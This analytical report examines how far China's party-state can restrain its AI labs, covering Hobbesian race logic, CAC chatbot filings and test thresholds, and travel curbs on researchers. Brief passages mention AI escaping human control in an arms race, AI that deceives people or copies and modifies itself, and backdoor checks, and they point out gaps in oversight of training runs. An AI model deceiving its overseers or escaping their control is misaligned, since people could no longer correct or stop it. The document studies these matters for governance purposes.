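# Chinese party-state authority over AI labs and the prospects for domestic restraint

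## The question: firms under a government, governments under no one

China's most capable AI models come mostly from private companies, but the party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it leads) can interfere with those companies in many ways. Officials can hold back a chatbot's launch, stop researchers from travelling and undo a foreign takeover. Since 16 October 2026, firms have also had to register with the Ministry of Commerce before transferring or licensing listed technology abroad, including model weights.

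People who worry about dangerous AI are interested in these powers because competition pushes developers to hurry. A company that wants another six months of testing may fear losing customers to a rival in the meantime. If a government can make every company under it slow down at once, companies have less reason to fear their domestic rivals, and only the competition between governments has no authority above it. Restraint here means slowing, limiting or stopping the development or release of a more capable model because of its dangers. It does not include political censorship of chatbots, however strict.

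### Hobbes on people and on kings

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the best-known account of what changes when competitors have a power above them. Chapter 13 starts from the claim that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by a trick or with the help of allies. Equal ability gives people equal hopes, so two people who want the same thing become enemies if only one can have it. Someone who plants a field must expect others to band together and take it, and the takers then face the same danger from the next group.

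Hobbes argues that the reasonable course in this position is anticipation, or mastering others before they become strong enough to be a danger. Even people who would be content with little have to do this, because some of their neighbours will gather more power than safety requires, and those who only defend themselves will not last. Greed and vanity also contribute to conflict in his account, but mutual fear would be enough to sustain it. As long as people have no assurance that others will leave them alone, he counts the whole period as war, even when nobody is fighting.

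A common power ends this. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), which applies the argument to software agents that learn by trial and error, describes the remedy as an authority able to reward and punish. Once a farmer and the neighbour can both count on that authority to punish attackers, neither needs to strike first.

Rulers themselves have no government above them. Hobbes writes that this independence keeps kings "in the state and posture of gladiators", with guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. The realist school of international relations builds on the same observation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations*, realists hold that no common authority makes and enforces rules among states, so each is responsible for its own survival. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI, arguing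 that states that want only to be safe may still race for AI capabilities because a rival's lead could threaten their economies and armies.

Hobbes thought that living without a government was worse than living under one that has rivals. He argued that people without a government have no farming, trade or building, because nobody can count on keeping the results. Kings at odds with each other still protect their subjects' work, so their rivalry does not cause the same misery. Lechner argues in *What Hobbes really thought about war* that the usual accounts exaggerate the likeness between individuals and states.

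AI may weaken the consolation, which depends on harm stopping somewhere near the border. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that in an arms race, humanity could lose control of AI altogether, meaning that an AI system acts outside human control and people cannot correct or stop it. The winning state's subjects would be no safer from this than anyone else.

### The claim under test

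Applied to China, this reasoning implies that Chinese labs (companies, or units of companies, that train large AI models) have a government that can restrain them, so the remaining problem is rivalry between governments, which no higher authority can police. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. The regulatory gap that Ferguson documents is mostly American. If the claim under test is right, China has to worry only about the race between superpowers.

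The physicist Max Tegmark makes a similar argument in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He expects that the United States and China could each adopt safety standards "purely out of national self-interest", without needing a treaty first, and so stop their own companies from deploying AI that nobody can control. *AI researchers don't understand the state* makes the related complaint that people in the field model the future as a game among companies and treat governments as background.

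Hobbes's argument does not fully establish the claim, however. His sovereign stops people from robbing and killing one another, partly so that they can trade. Commercial racing, in which firms hurry development to beat each other to users, money, staff or prestige, is ordinary business under that peace. A government has to decide that this kind of business is dangerous before it has any reason to suppress it. Hobbes also did not assume that companies would obey. *Cyber security and the Leviathan* (2022) notes that he saw corporations as parts of the state and also as a threat to it, like worms in a man's entrails.

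### The labs and what they make

China's AI labs include both start-ups and teams within much larger companies. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and MiniMax are also start-ups. The Qwen team is part of the online retailer Alibaba, and the Doubao team is part of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The Doubao app had 168 million monthly users when Alibaba was just launching its rival Qwen app, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China. Alibaba has also invested in three of its competitors, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax.

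According to Gul, dozens of other companies also train competitive models, including Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and the food-delivery firm Meituan. A state that wanted every company to slow down would have to monitor all of them.

A lab produces a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model gives good answers. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has about 3 trillion of them, according to Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), an article on how Chinese labs pay for their growth. Training compute is the amount of calculation needed to adjust the weights. A model's quality depends mainly on this compute, as Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* explains, although better methods can produce a better model with the same amount.

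A lab can keep its model's weights and sell access, or it can give the weights away. With access through an application programming interface (API), customers' programs send requests to a model running on the provider's machines, and the provider can cut them off at any time. DeepSeek opened an API service for its V4-Flash model in July 2026 (Liu, *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements*, 2026). Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot cut them off. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, outside services handled about 75% of the traffic to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5 in the 24 hours before 16 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026). An order to Z.ai to shut down its own servers would not, by itself, have stopped the traffic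 handled by outside services.

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a lab that is behind catch up cheaply. Huxiu presents Kimi K3 as a shift toward scale, correcting an earlier approach built on distillation and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Distillation is a problem for a government that wants restraint, because a small lab may pick up abilities from another lab's model without the huge training run that officials would be likely to notice.

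### The bodies above them

The sovereign is a crowd as well. At its head stands the Party centre: Xi Jinping, the Politburo and the Politburo's Standing Committee, which set priorities. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns those into national plans, such as the AI Plus plan of August 2025 for spreading AI through the economy. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, maps the offices underneath:

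- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, writes and enforces most of the binding rules on AI and reviews public AI services before launch. It doubles as the office of a Party commission that Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi, chairs.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy and has a large say over funding. After ChatGPT appeared, the leadership apparently gave it the job of coordinating AI policy across the ministries, but never announced this. How well the coordination works is unclear.
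- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) deals with industrial uses of AI and does much of the technical work behind the CAC's rules.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology advises the leadership on long-term strategy and funds major projects. Since 2023 it too has served as the office of a Party commission.
- The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers controls on technology exports.

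Some of these are government bodies and others belong to the Party, but Sheehan argues that the Party holds the real power, which it exercises through reporting lines and through Party committees inside the ministries. Provinces and cities form another layer. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, found that local governments use subsidies, tax breaks and grants to draw firms towards national goals, and seldom use restrictions.

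So many offices may not add up to one sovereign. Hobbes treats any division of sovereignty as equivalent to conflict between sovereigns, according to *Hobbes on the Natural Condition of Mankind*. Chinese agencies can at least agree on a text. MIIT's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025), a draft rule on ethics review, carried the names of eleven bodies. MIIT and nine other agencies issued the final version in April 2026, as Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* reports. But joint signatures don't settle which office would order a lab to stop training, or whether a city that had spent money on the lab would help or stall. The common Party leadership is the best reason to treat the offices as one actor, at least to begin with.

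### What it takes to stop a race

A small numerical example shows what a sovereign would have to do. Two labs each choose between holding back and racing. The table gives one lab's payoffs, and the other lab faces the same ones.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Lab races** | 4 | 1 |

Racing brings a lab 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Because racing brings 1 more in either case, both labs race and each ends up with 1, although each would have had 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

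Now suppose that a government imposes a fine F on a lab that races, and that it succeeds in doing so with probability p. Racing then costs pF on average, which cuts its advantage from 1 to 1 − pF. Holding back becomes the better choice, whatever the rival does, once

pF > 1.

If the fine is 3 and a racing lab has a 0.5 probability of being fined, the expected fine is 1.5. Racing against a lab that holds back then brings 2.5, which is less than the 3 from holding back, and racing against another racer brings −0.5, which is less than 0. Both labs therefore hold back, and each collects 3 and pays no fine. If the probability drops to 0.2, the expected fine falls to 0.6. Racing then brings 3.4 against a lab that holds back and 0.4 against a racer, so both labs race under the same law. The government would have to raise the fine above 5 to make up for the weaker enforcement.

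Suppose also that some part of the state pays each racing lab a subsidy S. The bar rises, and holding back is better only if

pF > 1 + S.

The expected fine of 1.5, which was enough before, no longer deters racing once the subsidy exceeds 0.5. This could easily happen unintentionally when one office regulates and another hands out grants. Uneven enforcement creates a different problem. If officials watch one lab closely and ignore the other, the first holds back and gets 0 while the second races and gets 4.

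If two governments replace the two labs and the payoffs stay the same, no one above them can impose a fine, so p is zero and no value of F will help. Inspections and threats of retaliation can partly replace the fine, but the two governments have to apply them to each other.

All of this depends on the payoffs, and several writers dispute them for states. If winning alone were worth 2 instead of 4, a state would do best to hold back as long as it was assured that its rival would too. *The Hopium Wars* goes further and calls the contest a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either crosses the line. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) assumes that states put their own survival first and argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating even then. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise holds that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. If they are right, a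 government has its own reasons to fine its labs, but it must also believe that they are right, and whether it does is harder to establish.

### Capacity, direction and willingness

Capacity is the state's ability to detect what a lab does and make it stop. In the example it corresponds to p and F together. A government that can close a company can impose a very large F, so most of the uncertainty is about p. The best evidence would be cases in which officials stopped a lab from doing something it badly wanted to do. The stage at which they intervened matters a lot, because reviewers who examine a chatbot before its public launch see a finished product and may know little about what the company is training or using internally. Signs of weak capacity would include a lab that carried on after being ordered to stop, a release that surprised officials, or a model that kept circulating after its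 developer withdrew it.

A state can have the power to stop a company without directing it, which would mean setting its goals, pace and methods. Published descriptions conflict on how far the Chinese state directs AI labs. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) attributes American innovation to private investment and Chinese innovation to state planning. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) describes artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental tasks, as a goal that the party-state has written into national and local plans with milestones up to 2035. Cheng and Lim examined company constitutions and procurement contracts and found looser state control. State investors typically held minority stakes and had some influence through board seats and preferred shares, while private managers, often the founders, ran the business. Firms also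 helped to shape the rules they had to follow.

Company documents are closer to the actual decisions than a national plan is, so the looser picture deserves more weight. But Cheng and Lim did not study DeepSeek or Moonshot, though they covered firms including Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek, and they do not claim to have found every channel of state influence. A plan that urges firms to do what is already profitable is weak evidence that the state directs them, whereas a lab that lost money by changing its schedule, chips or research on official instruction would be strong evidence.

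Willingness is whether the leadership wants labs to slow down, given what it expects to gain or lose. Tegmark's argument implies that it should, because AI that nobody can control would overthrow every existing centre of power, including the Party. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China was sceptical, telling CNBC, "I would not count on China to limit its own AI capabilities" (quoted in Newsio's *China's AI balancing act*, 2024). She pointed out that similar predictions about the internet had proved false. The comparison has some force, but the internet threatened the Party by letting people talk to each other, and officials learned to police that. They have no comparable experience with a system that escapes control.

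Speeches about safety are easy to make, so they can't show whether the leadership would restrain its labs. Stronger evidence would be a rule that binds labs during training, or a delay that officials ordered because a model was dangerous rather than because of its political output. Subsidies that keep growing as official warnings multiply would be evidence against restraint. The leadership's reasons also bear on the claim that interstate rivalry explains the race. The claim is right if Beijing lets its labs race because it fears falling behind the United States. If it lets them race for the sake of growth, or because cities want their own champions, the commercial race has domestic causes that no agreement with Washington would remove.

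## Approval before public launch and the rules on content

AI labs deal with the party-state most regularly just before a product reaches the public. A company that wants to open a chatbot to people in mainland China must file it with the internet regulator, the CAC, and wait for a filing number. The Chinese term for this filing, *bei'an*, means putting something on record, but in practice it works as an approval. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) compares the Chinese register with the British one. A Chinese company that fails to file may be unable to launch its product or may have to take it down, whereas a British government department can keep using an algorithm it has failed to register.

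### From news feeds to chatbots

The filing duty is older than ChatGPT. Official guidance proposed a register of algorithms in 2021, and the first binding rules took effect on 1 March 2022. They covered the software that chooses what people see in news feeds, short-video apps, search results and online shops. Article 1, in DigiChina's translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, lists aims including promoting socialist core values, safeguarding national security and protecting people's lawful rights. Some duties were ordinary consumer protection. For instance, companies had to let users switch off personalised recommendations and could not use customers' habits to charge them unreasonable prices.

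Companies had to file only if their services had "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", which roughly means the services could sway what many people think or bring them together to act. These companies also had to carry out a safety assessment.

In January 2023 a second set of rules applied the same test to "deep synthesis", or software that generates text, speech, music, images or virtual characters. The rules covered both the companies that supply the technology and those that offer it to users, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey of Chinese AI rules by three lawyers (解, 任 and 周, 2026). The CAC and six other bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023, and they took effect that August. The measures brought large language models into the system and are still the main legal basis for approving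 chatbots.

The regulator therefore inherited a test designed for media. Whether a company has to file depends on its audience, regardless of how powerful its model is. A model that only its developer's staff can use doesn't need approval, even if it is far more powerful than a public chatbot that does.

### One chatbot's route to launch

Suppose a lab in Hangzhou has trained its own language model and wants to offer the public a free chatbot. The lab has to file, because the rules require it for any service that could sway public opinion. The rules don't define that phrase, but Pi and colleagues found that in practice it covers every AI service open to the Chinese public, including image generators, APIs that ordinary users can reach and products developed abroad.

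The lab has to file twice, which Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Fangda Partners, call "dual filing" in *China Trends and Developments*. The algorithm filing goes to the central CAC through an online portal. The lab submits its business licence, the identity papers of its legal representative and of a named person responsible for the algorithm, and a signed letter of commitment. It also assesses its own security on one of seven CAC templates, which cover different kinds of algorithm. Two are for generative AI, one for companies that offer it to users and one for companies that supply the technology to other businesses. Both concentrate on national security, misinformation and harmful output. Officials also want to know how users reach each function, how many people use the product each month and how it protects children.

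The generative AI filing concerns the model itself and starts at the provincial office, in this case Zhejiang's. The lab adds its rules for data annotators (the people who label training examples), its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Much of the process happens offline, with officials and the company meeting to test the model and review the results, sometimes repeatedly. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for this part of the procedure. That probably gives officials some discretion, since they can delay a product by asking for more changes without formally refusing it.

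A national review follows the provincial one, according to *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* (Sabio, 2026), published by AppInChina, a company that sells help with these procedures. At a February 2026 press conference promoting the city's digital economy, Beijing officials said that the average filing there now took two months, after they had introduced one-to-one guidance for applicants (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). That average is weak evidence of how long officials might hold a model that worried them.

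Local governments often want the applications to succeed. Pi and colleagues note that Shenzhen has offered subsidies of up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm. A company can therefore collect a subsidy (S in the earlier example with fines and subsidies) for completing a procedure that is supposed to restrain it.

Once the CAC approves the filing, the chatbot gets a number and a place on a public list. The lab must display the model's name and number prominently in the product or on its details page. Outsiders learn little else. For the algorithm register, the CAC publishes Word files listing each algorithm's name, category, owner, product and purpose, but not the technical material.

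After launch, the lab has ten working days to report changes to the information it filed. It must monitor users' inputs and the model's outputs, employ enough people to do so, and suspend users who keep entering forbidden material. After an important update, it must repeat its own safety assessment.

A company that builds a product on someone else's filed model can use a lighter process, application registration (*dengji*). The local CAC office handles it and issues a launch number. Hospitals, insurers, the ride-hailing company Didi and the state news agency Xinhua have registered products this way. According to Sabio, a company qualifies only if it leaves the underlying model unchanged. A company that adjusts the weights, or runs an open-weight model for the public on its own machines, will probably need a full filing.

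### What the model has to pass

The tests come from a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but Pi and colleagues describe it as the de facto benchmark for getting a large model approved. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated it into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's cloud company are among the organisations that drafted the standard, so some labs helped write the tests for their own models.

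The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- Eight concern "socialist core values". They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, undermining national unity, and spreading terrorism, pornography or false information.
- Nine are forms of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or occupation.
- Five are commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets.
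- Seven concern other people's rights, including their health, reputation and privacy.
- Two apply to sensitive uses such as medical information, where inaccurate or unhelpful answers count as risks in themselves.

An answer passes if it contains none of the 31. For training data, the standard uses the term "illegal and unhealthy information", which mainly means material containing any of the first 29. The table gives the numerical tests.

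| What the assessor checks | Smallest sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Random sample, no size given | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type (text, images, audio, video) | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers, by hand | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
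| Answers, by software | 1,000 questions from the same bank | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The question bank for testing the model's answers needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the other risks. The company keeps a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords. It should update the keywords every week and the questions every month.

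Nearly all these numbers already appeared in TC260-003, a technical document that a national standards committee released in February 2024, available in English as CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The 2025 standard has the 5% limit on bad material in a data source and the 90% pass rate for answers in its main text, but puts the sample sizes and the refusal rates in an appendix marked "for reference". These last two were requirements in the 2024 document, although a company could report that it had failed one, explain why and describe its plans to fix the problem.

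The last two rows of the table make it hard for a lab to pass by having its chatbot decline political questions. The questions that a model should answer have to cover China's political system, image, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", and it can refuse only one in twenty of them. Its answers also can't harm the national image. The safest course for the lab is to train the model to give approved answers, and a researcher who counted only refusals would miss that kind of censorship.

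CSET makes a similar point about a companion standard on training data. In the introduction to its translation of the draft, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, CSET explains that the standard's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as well as protecting people from physical harm.

The numerical tests all measure the content of data or answers, so they hardly fit Pi and colleagues' description of the model filing as a check on a model's technical capability and controllability. A model could become much better at hacking or research without its scores changing. The 2024 document included a passage on the need for companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but the 2025 standard does not.

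### How much a question bank can reveal

The tests serve their actual purpose fairly well. Suppose assessors draw 1,000 questions at random from a very large pool, a test that takes a small team a few days. A model that gives acceptable answers 92% of the time would reach the 90% mark about 99 times out of 100, while one that does so 88% of the time would reach it about 3 times out of 100.

In practice, the test is easier because the lab builds its own question bank. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. A lab can therefore train its model on the same questions it will later use to test it, and a high score may show only that the model has learned the bank. The provincial office's testing is a better check because the lab can't be sure what officials will ask.

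Rare behaviour is much harder to catch. If a model does something unacceptable once in 10,000 answers, a test of 1,000 random questions will miss it about 90% of the time. This may not matter much for political content, because officials can tolerate an occasional bad answer and order a correction when a user posts one online. But even one answer that helps someone make a weapon could be unacceptable.

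### Filters and weights

A company can censor a chatbot by putting a filter around the model that blocks questions or deletes answers containing forbidden keywords. It can also change the model itself, by removing material from the training data or by rewarding approved answers during training.

The standard calls for both. The 90% pass rate applies to the model's original output, before any further processing, so a lab can't meet it with a good filter alone. When the lab publishes its weights, the filter stays on the company's servers, but the effects of training remain in the downloaded model. People abroad who run the model on their own machines should therefore still encounter some of the political slant that the lab trained into it for the Chinese market.

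A researcher could measure how much censorship remains in a downloaded model by asking it and the official chatbot the same political questions in Chinese and in English. If the downloaded copy refused less often, the chatbot's filter would probably explain the difference. Slanted answers from the copy would more likely come from training, and a foreign model's answers to the same questions would provide a baseline. Even if the Chinese regulator makes a lab publish a model that gives approved answers, people who download the weights can retrain it to answer differently, and the regulator can't stop all of them.

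The standard is meant to keep some control over models that run on the phone itself. The user must first activate such a model through an official channel. The phone must then screen answers, keep logs and fetch new keyword lists whenever it is online. Ten services of this kind completed their filings between July and October 2026.

### How many services have got through

By 30 June 2026, companies had completed filings for 988 generative AI services and registrations for 598 applications, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) notice relayed in Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Four months later, the totals had reached 1,245 and 955, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

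The table shows the count in successive notices. The 2025 figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The January to April 2026 figures come from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and the next Digital Policy Alert entry. The July and August figures come from Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

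| Period | New filings | New registrations | Total filings | Total registrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 446 | 330 | 748 | 435 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 46 | 796 | 481 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 49 | 868 | 530 |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 68 | 988 | 598 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 133 | 1,112 | 731 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 224 | 1,245 | 955 |

There were 497 new filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Registrations grew even faster, from 46 in the first two months of the year to 224 in September and October. Full filings still outnumber registrations, even though far more companies use models than train them. One likely reason is that a company needs a full filing even if it has only adjusted someone else's model.

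These totals don't measure how strict the CAC is, because the notices leave out applications that officials rejected or companies gave up on. A thousand approvals could mean that almost everyone passes, or that companies fix their models before they apply. But the pace suggests that scrutiny is limited. In September and October the CAC completed more than two filings a day, each with a large bundle of technical documents, and Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify what companies submit.

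Many AI products also break the rules. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that in July 2026 the CAC announced the results of the first stage of a clean-up campaign, which had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information. At the end of June the two official lists together had fewer than 1,600 entries. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because a missing filing was only one of the violations the campaign targeted. Still, thousands of products evidently reached the public before officials acted against them. Some products get past the approval system, but officials can find products that ordinary users can find, even if they find them late.

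The fines would matter little to a large lab. Under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, a company that fails to correct certain violations faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, according to Digital Policy Alert. Losing the product would hurt much more. Yin and colleagues warn that the CAC may take down unfiled services, especially those with many users or illegal content, and that app stores now check for compliance before they list an AI service. Prosecutors can also get involved. The founder of Alien Chat, an AI companion service, is facing criminal charges over pornographic content that the AI generated.

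### Where the approval stops

The Interim Measures apply to services that generate content for "the public within the territory of the People's Republic of China". The law firm Han Kun (2023) concluded when they came out that they do not cover research and internal applications. As long as a lab does not open a model to the public, it can train the model, test it and let its own engineers use it without filing anything under these rules. It could even use the model to write code or produce training data for a more powerful successor.

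The filing rules are less clear for sales to other businesses. Sabio advises companies to check each case, because local officials differ over when a service for a closed group of customers counts as public. A lab might earn a lot from such customers before anyone decided it should have filed.

The Measures also do not cover services for users outside mainland China. CSET's translators point out that the Chinese term for the territory covers only the mainland, so Hong Kong counts as outside. A Chinese lab could therefore offer a model abroad without filing it at home, although it may now need an export registration from the Ministry of Commerce. Foreign companies must file their services for the mainland public, and Yin and colleagues report that the CAC tends to be more cautious about products that depend on foreign infrastructure. Apple had to complete a filing to extend its AI features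 to iPads and laptops, according to a November 2026 headline carried with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

A company that downloads an open-weight model and offers it to the Chinese public has to file with the regulator, but a person who runs the same model privately does not, because they aren't offering a service to anyone. The regulator can control the app stores and apps through which most people use the model, but not the downloaded copies.

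Updates are probably the biggest gap for a lab that has already filed. A chatbot can keep its name while the model behind it changes every few weeks. The standard leaves it to the company to carry out the reassessment after an "important" update, and doesn't define "important". Companies must report changes to their filed information, yet the notice for September and October lists only one changed filing, when more than 1,100 services were on file. It is hard to believe that only one of them changed its model in two months, so most updates probably either don't count as changes or don't appear in the public notice.

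DeepSeek's record in the separate algorithm register supports the same conclusion. Pi and colleagues found that the company had only two entries by November 2025, although it had released more than two models by then. Its first entry appeared in June 2024, seven months before the model that made it famous. Officials may have reviewed later versions privately, but the register doesn't show that anyone approved each new model before users got it. CSET doubts that the standard's stricter parts are enforceable when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

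### From censoring answers to stopping training

A state that can control what every chatbot says about Tiananmen Square may not be able to stop a lab from building a dangerous model, but both tasks require a credible threat. The threat of losing the Chinese market is a serious one for any lab that depends on it.

It is easier to check whether a chatbot is censored than to find out what the lab has done. An official can open the chatbot and ask it questions. Users, journalists and rival companies can do the same, and the company can't easily tell an inspector from a customer. Nobody can check for a training run this way, because it takes place inside a data centre and there is no model to question until the lab releases it. Even a finished model's answers are a poor guide, because a chatbot that refuses to discuss explosives may still contain detailed information about them.

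The lab's own interests differ too. Censoring a model costs some money and perhaps some quality, but every competitor in the Chinese market has to do it as well. Stopping a training run could cost the lab its place among the leaders. If c is what a lab loses by obeying, it will obey when the expected punishment is larger:

pF > c.

Suppose the punishment F is 3 in both cases. If officials would detect an uncensored chatbot with probability 0.9, the expected punishment is 2.7, far more than the 0.2 the lab would lose by censoring it, so the lab complies. If they would detect a forbidden training run with probability 0.2, the expected punishment is 0.6, less than the 1 the lab would lose by giving up the run, so the lab goes ahead. These numbers are invented, but they show how the same threat from the same government could get obedience on censorship but not on training.

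A defender of the stronger view could reply that the approval process already involves inspecting a lab's internal work, and would be partly right. Under the standard, assessors review training records, sample thousands of items of training data, check for backdoors (hidden triggers that change how a model behaves) and interview staff. A regulator that can demand all this could also require labs to disclose how much computing power they used, and refuse to approve models above a limit. This would require no new agency, and labs are already used to the paperwork.

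But the assessors see records that the company has kept and chosen to hand over, usually after training is finished. A lab that wanted to hide a large run could leave it out, and one that never applied for a launch would hand over nothing. To catch either, officials would need other information, such as electricity use, chip purchases, cloud-computing bills or tips from employees. The Chinese state may well be able to get this information, but the filing system doesn't supply it, so the CAC's success in censoring chatbots is weak evidence that the state could detect a secret training run.

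The CAC could also slow the labs down without having to detect anything, by not approving new models. That would quickly hurt a lab that depends on Chinese customers. It would do less harm to a lab with patient investors or a large business abroad, and any lab could keep training its next model while it waited.

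## Travel limits on AI researchers and executives

Besides controlling AI products through the approval system, officials have been tightening control over the people who build them since early 2025. They first advised AI researchers not to visit the United States, and later required some researchers and some of their families to ask permission for any trip abroad. News reports on these restrictions cite no published rule, and most rely on unnamed sources.

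### From advice to permission

In early March 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were warning leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers against travel to the United States. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*, officials wanted executives in AI and other strategic industries to visit the US and its allies only when necessary, but did not ban travel. That month, insiders said DeepSeek employees who worked on its AI models had to hand in their passports and could no longer travel freely. The company had about 130 employees at the time, and it is unclear how many handed in their passports.

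It was also unclear whether DeepSeek's managers or the state had made the decision. DeepSeek had just become famous and had its own reasons to stop staff from taking its methods to a rival. But officials in Zhejiang, the home province of DeepSeek's parent company, were already screening potential investors before they could meet its managers, so state involvement is plausible. The press reported further limits on DeepSeek's executives in December 2025.

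On 26 May 2026, Bloomberg reported that government agencies had begun requiring selected people at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. The full story, republished by ThePrint as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), adds that some AI engineers at private firms already had to report their travel plans but did not necessarily need approval.

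Bloomberg next reported, on 28 September 2026, that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now also need approval to travel, even for short trips, according to a summary by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026). The requirement is not a total travel ban, and it may not apply to the families of everyone whose own travel is restricted. Two of Bloomberg's sources said that agencies had already told several specialists about it, according to the Ukrainian site Internetua (2026), and officials plan to add more people over time.

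### Who needs permission

The practice comes from the state sector. China has for years restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state-owned firms. Herald Economy (2026), a South Korean newspaper, reports that such limits have also covered families. State-owned firms often keep their senior executives' passports.

Bloomberg's sources said that officials add people in the private AI industry to the list based on their importance to the country, rather than on seniority or employer alone. A young engineer who has found a better way to train models could therefore need permission to travel while a vice-president of advertising does not. The people officials have notified include founders, researchers and executives.

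Bloomberg attributes the decisions only to "relevant authorities", so it is unclear which office approves trips, how long it takes to decide or how often it refuses. It is also unclear who holds the passports. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes researchers at other private companies surrendering theirs to their employers. But Bloomberg's article mentions this practice only at state-owned firms, and The Next Web also gives the wrong year for the DeepSeek episode. DeepSeek remains the only private lab with a specific report of staff handing in passports.

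An employer's control over travel, such as keeping someone's passport, is separate from a government ban on leaving the country. *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* (Song and Guan, 2026) explains the difference for public officials. Breaking an employer's rules on travel approval is generally an internal matter, whereas border officers enforce a ban only after a competent authority has imposed it and notified them. An employer's approval also doesn't stop another authority from imposing a ban. If listed AI researchers are in the same position, a lab's management could approve a trip that the state then blocks.

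The permission requirement probably exists. Bloomberg's two reports, four months apart, cite several people, agree with each other and describe an extension of a practice China already used elsewhere. But the requirement has little independent confirmation. Reuters could not immediately verify the May report (Ghosh, 2026, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*), and DeepSeek, Alibaba and the industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions. The many articles in other languages mostly retell Bloomberg, so they add little evidence. None of them gives the number of people on the list, which could be in the tens or the thousands.

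### The published rules on leaving China

A new regulation on entering and leaving the country took effect on 15 September 2026, less than two weeks before the report about families. Premier Li Qiang signed it in July, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). Under Article 4, the Ministry of Commerce and other central government departments may bar Chinese citizens from leaving if they violate rules on export control or on the import and export of technology in a way that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security.

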